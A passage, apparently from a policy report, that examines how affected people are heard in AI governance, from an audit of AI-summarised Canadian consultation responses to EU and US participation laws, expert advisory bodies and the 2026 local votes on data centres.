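| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
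| Trust | Trust through Transparency and Regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that critics were excluded at up to 90 times the rate of people who agreed with mainstream policy. That figure compares the extremes, and two groups don't fit the pattern. Almost none of the sceptics about AI in education fell below the cut-off. Half of the group named after transparency and regulation did, although the trust summary opens with transparency, accountability and governance. The published totals also imply that at most about ten people in a group of 415 sceptics on the trust topic were excluded.

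Counting all the critical and sceptical groups together gives a fairer picture. On education, about 34% of their responses fell below the cut-off, against 8% of everyone else's. On trust, it was about 30% against 8%. Critics' responses were still roughly four times as likely as others' to fall below the cut-off. Mahajan found the same pattern with two other embedding models. Short answers don't seem to explain the gap, since Mahajan estimates that brevity lowers a score by about 0.04, while the most distrustful group scored 0.22 below the average for its topic.

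*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a similar pattern when AI models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model represented minority opinions less well than others, which the paper attributes partly to their scarcity. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to how often it appeared would also say little about rare views, so some of the loss may be a normal result of condensing the text.

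### What a similarity score can miss

Mahajan treats a low coverage score as a reason to investigate, not as proof that anyone left a view out. In Mahajan's example, a person writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and a summary might fairly describe this as concern about job displacement. The score would be moderate even though the summary kept the point.

High coverage doesn't prove that a view was included, either. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that two nearly identical sentences about research funding had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one was changed to mean the opposite. That test used a different embedding model, but *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) also treats arguments on the same topic with opposite conclusions as the hard case for such models. A response saying "schools should not teach with AI" might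 therefore score well against a sentence in favour of it. This could be why the education sceptics look so well represented, but only reading their responses would settle it.

Mahajan also compared key phrases. About 77% of the phrases in the education summary came from respondents, but only 13% of respondents' phrases made it into the summary. Respondents produced 2,272 different phrases and the summary had 30, so even a fair summary would have had a high first percentage and a low second one. The figures therefore don't support Mahajan's claim that the pattern is inconsistent with "good-faith compression".

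The audit covers only the six sentences on each topic. Elsewhere in its report, ISED describes people as divided between "optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". Some of the people Mahajan classes as excluded from the education summary may have recognised their view in that description. Nobody wrote a summary by hand for comparison, so the audit can't show that AI was at fault. The law professor Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that people also slant information.

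### Filtering before and after the summary

Part of the mismatch came from the questions. The department asked how Canada could "enhance AI literacy", so someone who wanted AI kept out of schools had to raise that view without being asked about it. Several of the 26 questions mention risks, limitations or biases, so the campaign group OpenMedia overstates the problem when it complains, in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*, that the survey asked almost nothing about harms and risks. But the department never asked whether there are places where Canada shouldn't use AI. This is what Pandey and Saxena mean by settling the categories before anyone speaks.

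Comparing responses with official summaries cannot detect the views of people who never responded. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of public comments on AI policy in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with how each government had asked. Scassa notes that a one-month deadline favours people with time and resources. More than 150 individuals and organisations signed an open letter against the Canadian process, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, and some of them set up a rival People's Consultation. Future of Good reports in *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* that it drew 65 submissions.

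Filtering continued after the summary. The trust summary reports that many people expressed "strong skepticism toward generative AI". The web page that introduces the report, ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, omits this scepticism and lists the themes for the same topic as oversight, certification, specific risks, compliance and public literacy. Later in 2026, the minister's message in ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* called the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted".

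The strategy cites figures showing that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. But it presents these figures under the heading of an adoption gap and names low trust and low literacy as the main constraints. It therefore treats distrust of AI as an obstacle to using more of it. Some people would probably worry less if they knew more, but a literacy course doesn't address the objections of people who understand the technology quite well and still don't want it in their children's classrooms.

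The government also asked a task force of 28 experts for advice and received 32 reports. Michael Geist, another law professor, found in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that the official summary had softened the experts' disagreements. Some wanted regulation quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow AI's use and burden Canadian firms, but the summary presents trust and safety as largely settled. Geist based his comparison on his own AI-generated summaries, so it needs checking against the reports. If he is right, the official summary left out strong opinions from both sides, which looks more like a department's habit of avoiding conflict than hostility to critics of AI.

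Anyone can check, because ISED published the task force's reports and the raw responses. Scassa credits the department for this, and Mahajan could not have done the audit without them. But the department was less open about its method. When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the responses, for *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the minister's office didn't say. BetaKit did its own keyword count and found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Keywords don't show which side people took, but readers can still learn more about the balance from these rough figures than from the official report, which gives no numbers for its themes.

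### What a reasoned reply would contain

Even if Detroit had kept a full transcript and ISED had summarised every objection perfectly, both could still have acted as they did. Officials can record an objection without acting on it, and they can also consider it and reasonably reject it. Detroit's councillors were elected by a majority-Black city, and some of its residents presumably wanted the police to have the software. Neither study can show whether officials ignored an objection or considered it and found it unconvincing, because officials seldom wrote down why they rejected it.

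Pandey and Saxena argue that an institution's silence is itself harmful, because people who speak repeatedly without getting an answer gradually lose their sense that they can act politically at all. Their evidence is slight. It is mainly Petty's remark, after years of campaigning, that she was "beyond exhausted", and losing is tiring even when campaigners are told the reasons. But Pandey and Saxena have identified an answer as something an institution could give people without agreeing to their demands.

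*DOCKET* (2026) explains that when an American federal agency makes rules, anyone may submit "data, views, or arguments," and the agency must answer the significant ones. Somebody still has to decide which comments are significant, so the agency's categories can affect which ones get answered. The duty at least prevents an agency from counting a serious objection without answering it.

As an example of a reasoned reply at the benefits hearing, suppose the council has traced some withdrawn claims and then voted to buy the system.

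> You asked us not to buy this system, for two reasons. First, you told us that honest people give up their claims after it flags them. We traced 100 withdrawn claims, and 30 came from people who had a right to the money. We have stopped counting withdrawals as frauds prevented, and the vendor has removed the address field. Second, you said the city should not treat anyone as a suspect because of a computer's score. Seven of us disagree and think a score is acceptable if we keep paying people while an investigator checks, which we will do from April. Four of us agree with you and voted against the purchase for that reason. If an audit in October finds that more than 5 in 100 honest people flagged still give up, we will end the contract. You can challenge any of this at our meeting in May.

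The reply starts with what the claimants asked for, including the demand that the council rejected. It answers the factual objection with evidence and the moral one with a reason. It also states who disagreed, what would change the decision, and when the claimants can respond. The council could only have written this reply after the hearing, unlike a stock sentence such as "we take residents' concerns about delays seriously."

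Tate's answer in Detroit needed more explanation. He could have said how often the software misidentified Black residents, why other cities' bans hadn't persuaded him, and what error rate would change his vote. Petty might have found all of these reasons inadequate, but she would have known which ones to dispute.

A department with 64,600 answers can't reply to each person, but it could reply once to each distinct objection and publish a list of the responses that raised it. Mahajan's program sorted responses on two topics into 16 groups, and a government could easily write 16 short replies. Mahajan has also released a free tool with a page where people can check whether a summary represented their submission. A group of several hundred responses will contain more than one objection, so people would need a way to report that theirs went unanswered.

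Replying takes time, and officials who must give reasons may learn to write cautious, lawyer-approved ones. A duty to reply also leaves the decision with the council, which could give the claimants a bad reason and buy the system anyway. But the claimants could then show that reason to a journalist, a court or the voters and ask the council to defend it, which they can't do with an entry like "staff to monitor".

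## How much say affected people get: laws, company practice and public votes

Even if the council has to give claimants reasons, it still makes the decision alone. Claimants would have more power if they could delay the purchase until somebody had traced the withdrawn claims, and more still if they could stop it. The table lists the powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it would mean at the benefits hearing | A real example |
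|---|---|---|
| Being asked | The council invites claimants' views and can ignore them | The European Union's duty to seek people's views on some risky uses of their data |
| Being answered | The council also has to say what it did with those views, and why | A bill in the US Congress in 2022, which did not become law |
| Delaying a decision | The council can't buy the system until it has taken certain steps or a set time has passed | Six-month pauses on data centres that voters in Maine approved in 2026 |
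| Blocking a decision | Claimants, or voters, can refuse the system | Local bans on data centres that voters in several US states approved in 2026 |

Kaminski and Malgieri, two law professors who surveyed European and American laws on data and AI up to early 2025, knew of none that requires a company or public body to adopt affected people's recommendations. Most of the laws they surveyed encourage consultation but don't require it.

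### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data must first assess its impact. Article 35(9) requires the organisation to seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". Kaminski and Malgieri call this requirement significant on paper. But the official guidelines suggest that a simple survey could be enough, and regulators don't check every assessment. A European city planning to score claimants could probably comply by sending a few hundred of them a questionnaire with no question about whether they should be scored at all.

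Article 22 gives individuals a stronger right. In most cases, an organisation may not leave a decision with serious effects entirely to an automated system. Where the law allows this, the person affected must be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A flagged claimant might use this right to get her payments restarted, though the city could reply that an investigator makes the real decision. Even if she won, she would have had no say in whether the city bought the system.

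She could also act with others. Article 80 lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to bring complaints and court claims for them, but not to help decide how anyone uses their data. Under a separate EU law, the Data Governance Act, a data cooperative can negotiate terms for its members before they agree to share their data. This does little for claimants, who must share their data to be paid.

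The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires even less consultation. Under Article 27, certain organisations, including public bodies, must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected and how the system could harm them, but they don't have to consult those people. Only recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups, and it creates no duties. According to Kaminski and Malgieri, the European Parliament had proposed a duty to consult, with an exemption for small and medium-sized businesses. Article 95 encourages participation through voluntary codes of conduct.

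Lawmakers have since postponed even the assessments. The European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They are now in force and, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), move the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Most duties for these systems had been due to start in August 2026. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which campaigns on civic freedoms, objects in *AI Omnibus* that lawmakers made these changes "without a proper impact assessment and public consultations".

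Changes to the GDPR are in a separate package. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the package still had to go through the legislative process, and that disagreement had delayed a vote planned for 29 June. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned in February that the package would exempt more data uses from impact assessments. Because Article 35(9) applies only during an assessment, each new exemption would also remove an occasion to ask people for their views. Article 22 may be safer, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text among national governments seemed to have dropped the proposed changes to it.

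### American state and city laws

In the United States, the rules vary by state. Colorado's privacy rules tell companies to involve outsiders in their data assessments "where appropriate" and list who contributed. In December 2023, California's privacy agency circulated a draft that would have required businesses that consulted nobody outside to explain why. By November 2024, its formal proposal said only that businesses "may" consult outsiders. Kaminski and Malgieri found the same softening between drafts of the NIST risk guide.

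The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required more than any of these. It would have made companies record which recommendations from outsiders they had used, which they had rejected, and why. A flagged claimant could have used this record if she had been able to see it.

Washington State and Colorado give residents a limited power to delay the use of facial recognition. Before using it, a state agency must publish a report on the technology, take public comments, hold at least three community meetings and consider the issues people raise. Opponents can organise during this process, but the agency still decides whether to use the technology.

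Seattle has gone furthest in reserving seats for affected communities. City departments need council approval to acquire surveillance technology, and a seven-member working group assesses how each request would affect civil liberties. At least five members must represent organisations that serve or protect communities with a history of disproportionate surveillance. But the group only advises, like Oakland's privacy commission. A national study cited by Kaminski and Malgieri cast doubt on the usefulness of many community boards that advise the police.

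A Colorado law reserved one seat on a facial recognition task force for someone representing "disproportionately impacted communities" and, unusually, defines the term. The definition, borrowed from environmental law, covers small census areas where more than 40% of households have low incomes, belong to minorities or spend over 30% of their income on housing. State agencies can also add communities with a history of discrimination. Officials can apply the numerical test without deciding case by case who deserves a voice. But the test mostly identifies places, so a disabled claimant who lives in a prosperous district might not count.

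Kaminski and Malgieri attribute the weakness of these laws to an odd alliance between campaigners, who wanted communities to govern technology from below, and many lawmakers, who preferred to let companies manage their own risks. Both groups supported consulting affected people, so the laws included consultation, but as a way to manage a system's risks rather than a way to refuse the system. This is a plausible explanation of the wording, but they offer it as an interpretation and don't trace how each law was negotiated.

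### The information and expertise that participants need

People who have a right to be asked may still be unable to say anything useful. In *Voices In, Voices Out*, Kaminski examined several laws and official guides and concluded that none adequately works out how to give affected people the transparency and expertise they need to have real influence.

The benefits hearing shows why they need both transparency and expertise. Suppose the city gives the claimants' representative the engineer's two percentages but not the share of claims that are fraudulent. The city has then not been transparent enough for her to work out how many flagged people are honest. If she gets the third figure but nobody shows her how to combine it with the others, she lacks expertise and may still assume that most flagged people are cheating.

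Privacy laws require organisations to give information to individuals, regulators, experts and the general public, but seldom to affected groups as groups. Companies often show a system to experts under confidentiality agreements, which empowers the experts but no one else. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest that regulators could pass on the results of risk assessments, such as error rates for different groups, and that laws could guarantee participants access to neutral specialists.

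Kaminski and Malgieri know of no law that specifically funds affected people to prepare. They favour public money, because people paid by the company developing a system may find it harder to object to that system. The money could come from ordinary budgets, fines on large technology companies or a special tax, though Kaminski and Malgieri doubt that there is much political support for this.

More invitations would make the shortage worse, because in Europe the same few organisations would have to follow the Commission's AI Office, the standards bodies, each country's regulators and many separate impact assessments. Kaminski and Malgieri would involve them more in setting general policy, so that they didn't have to repeat the same argument about every system. This would save a lot of effort, but people often recognise a problem only when they see a particular system, as the claimant did with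 the address field.

### Who sits on official expert bodies

Governments have also set up permanent bodies to advise on AI. The UN General Assembly, in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), created a 40-member scientific panel to report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It asked the Secretary-General to recommend members on the basis of "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer.

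More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the artificial intelligence panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that, in the debate, the United States objected to the panel itself, Ukraine questioned the independence of the Russian nominee, and several states asked for a stronger voice for developing countries. It does not report anyone asking for seats for the people affected by AI systems.

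The United Nations panel has no seats reserved for affected communities. *Panel Members* lists 40 people, most of them professors or computer scientists, and several work for companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. One member, Sonia Livingstone, studies children's rights online. All members serve in a personal capacity, and none of the biographies describes its subject as representing an affected community.

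A fair defence of this is that the panel summarises research and can't set rules, so people may not be owed a seat on it as they would be on a body that made decisions about them. But the Assembly didn't treat expertise as enough. It also required a balance of regions and of men and women, presumably in part because people from different places notice different things. That reasoning is close to Haraway's view, and it seems to apply equally to people who have lived under an automated benefits system. A panel that only reviews existing research will also miss problems that nobody has studied yet, and this panel's main way of hearing from outsiders is to consult "external experts" informally.

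Article 67 of the EU's AI Act sets up an advisory forum whose membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and it names civil society alongside industry and academia. But the European Commission appoints the members from among stakeholders with "recognised expertise in the field of AI", so a claimant who knew exactly how a fraud score goes wrong might not qualify.

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission announced 174 members of the AI Act's advisory forum, chosen from more than 700 applicants. The Commission says they will give opinions and recommendations when requested by it or by the AI Board, which represents the member states. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) adds that the Commission must consult the forum when it asks for technical standards or writes common specifications. The forum therefore has a firm right to be consulted on these standards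 and specifications, though most affected people would find them hard to discuss without help.

Affected groups have some presence. ERGO Network's *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* (2026) announced that the network, which works with Roma organisations across Europe, had won a place among the 174. Its communications manager, who also leads its AI work, will represent it. ERGO Network is the only Roma organisation in the group, so it will need allies on almost every issue.

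Non-profits may not have enough votes to win decisions on the EU AI Act Advisory Forum. According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), 36 members represent organisations registered as non-profits. If the forum decided by simple majority and everyone voted, they would need another 52 votes. The members had not yet settled their rules in early July, so they could still agree to publish minority opinions. ECNL, which has a seat on the forum, complains that the selection finished nine months after applications closed. By then, the forum had missed the chance to advise on the guidelines for high-risk systems and on the amendments that delayed the duties for those systems.

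### What companies do

Companies mostly ask people for their views without letting them make decisions. Most of the 80 participatory AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed in 2023 had only consulted people. *Going public*, a study by Groves and colleagues from the same year, drew on interviews with 12 practitioners and specialists about participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees thought participation was worthwhile, but it was expensive, separate teams did it in isolation, companies had no incentive to be open about it, and participants had no power to decide anything.

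These studies are three years old, and consultations have since grown larger and tried new methods. Anthropic had 1,000 Americans vote on principles for its model, and Anthis and colleagues have tested agents that could represent many more people. But asking a thousand people instead of twelve doesn't give them any more power, because the company still decides whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

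The change in technical standards, which spell out how companies can comply with the AI Act, is more promising. The Act requires standards organisations to make room for affected groups, and Kaminski and Malgieri report that a wider range of people than usual has taken part as a result, though they call the arrangement "nascent and imperfect". This suggests that an outside legal duty can bring people in where goodwill has not, but taking part doesn't guarantee them influence over what a standard says.

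### The data centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Voters didn't need a degree, an invitation or recognised expertise, and an engineer's vote counted the same as anyone else's. They favoured limiting data centres in 40 of the 41 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). The table groups the measures by what they did.

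| Measures | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans on data centres | 17 | Voters approved all of them |
| Rezoning land, allowing data centres on a site, or upholding terms for talks with a developer | 6 | Voters defeated all of them |
| Six-month pauses | 3 | Voters approved all of them |
| A public vote on certain large projects in future | 2 | Voters approved both |
| Zoning rules or financial guarantees | 3 | Voters approved all of them |
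| Non-binding statements for or against data centres | 9 | Voters took the side against data centres every time |
| A review requirement for certain developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Voters defeated it |

Nine of the data center measures put to voters were not binding, and several others only set conditions. Mahoney (2026) therefore overstates the results in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. But Mahoney also reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, so in those places the people who objected also wrote the question. The Canadians who wanted AI kept out of schools didn't have that chance, because the government's survey had no question about it.

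Jamil Davis, an organiser with the group Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also describes concern about electricity costs, along with land use and local control. Residents know what they pay for electricity, but they can't tell from the bill how much of an increase is due to data centres and how much to fuel prices or grid repairs.

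Voters could also get things that are hard to win at a hearing. In Grove City, Ohio, developers now need voters' approval for any project that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. This gives voters a continuing power to block large projects, which developers have to consider before choosing a site. In Perry, Ohio, developers of the largest data centres who want certain tax incentives must first give the community financial guarantees.

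A public vote on a data centre can't settle whether the voters are right about the facts. If 70% of a town believes that the centre would double its water bills, the size of that majority isn't evidence that it would. A town also can't control what is built outside its borders. If the developer moves ten miles away and connects to the same grid, the town avoids the noise but may pay just as much for electricity. Because the vote covers only the building, residents who defeat a data centre gain no say over the AI systems that would have run in it.

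Votes like these also suit some affected communities much better than others. The people near a proposed data centre may well be most of a small town's electorate. Benefit claimants are a minority almost everywhere, so a city-wide vote on the fraud score would leave the decision to people it will never flag, many of whom might like the idea of catching cheats. Claimants would be better protected by a power of their own, or by rights that a majority couldn't vote away.

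### Objections to stronger powers

Kaminski and Malgieri would like the law to go further. They suggest requiring companies to report when they override affected people's objections, and letting enough objections trigger an investigation, or even a ban or recall. They also discuss law professor Ngozi Okidegbe's proposal to let communities veto some state uses of algorithms. They want groups to have a right to contest a system already in use, with a real chance of changing it or ending its use.

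Critics of such powers worry that good systems would arrive later and that small companies might not be able to afford the wait. These drawbacks are real, but in the benefits hearing example, delay would also prevent some errors. Suppose the city receives 10,000 claims a year and claimants can delay the system for three months. In that time, the system would have scored 2,500 claims and caught 60 of the 75 frauds among them, though caseworkers would have caught some of those 60 anyway. It would also have wrongly flagged about 240 honest people.

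Three months would be long enough to trace a batch of withdrawn claims, so the council would also learn something. Delaying other systems can do more harm. If a hospital delays a program that diagnoses strokes more accurately than its doctors, the wait harms patients, who are also affected people. A power to delay is easiest to defend when it has a fixed end, like the six-month pauses in Maine, and when somebody has to use the time to answer a particular question. Without these conditions, opponents can keep asking for more time.

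A second worry is that a small, organised group would capture the power. Suppose the 1,210 flagged claimants elect a committee that can veto the system, but only one in ten votes. A majority of 61 people could then choose who decides for everyone who claims benefits. Kaminski and Malgieri accept that better-resourced groups might use strong powers at the expense of more vulnerable ones. Okidegbe proposes selecting members much as juries are selected, which makes it much harder for an organised group to fill the seats. The people selected would still need pay, time and advice.

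Defenders of vetoes can also point out that bodies with weak powers get captured too. Companies and their lawyers are organised and can afford to attend every meeting of an advisory body. By Mahoney's figures, 77% of voters in the November votes rejected data centre development, so the opponents there were not a small minority. But a committee with a veto can still be captured, so a council that grants one should check whom the committee represents and let those people replace it.

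The most difficult objection to a veto is that it can block benefits to people beyond those who hold it. Suppose ten towns need one data centre between them. It would be worth £2 million to each town and cost the host £5 million in noise and lost land. Together the towns would gain £15 million, but the host would lose £3 million. If each town can refuse to host it, all ten will, and none will get the benefit.

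The usual reply is that a veto makes people bargain. If the other nine towns pay the host £400,000 each, it receives £3.6 million and comes out £600,000 ahead, while each of the others still gains £1.6 million. Without a veto, the nine would have no reason to pay and could put the data centre in the town least able to resist. Mahoney reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and that Black environmental campaigners have long demanded a real say in whether polluting facilities are built near them.

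Bargaining can fail when ten towns each hold out for more money, or when some people would refuse any price for their water or their health. A state could keep the power to override a local refusal in such cases, provided it published its reasons, paid compensation and let a court review the decision. This would weaken the veto, but a town guaranteed compensation and an explanation would still be in a much stronger position than one that may only comment.

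This objection has less force against a veto for benefit claimants. If they blocked the fraud score, no neighbouring city would lose anything, and the council could still investigate fraud with its own staff. Local taxpayers would lose whatever the system would have saved, after subtracting the cost of wrongful flags and withdrawn claims. But the staff might discriminate too, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers. A claimants' committee that could refuse the new system but had no say over the old one might protect an arrangement that treated some of its own members worse.
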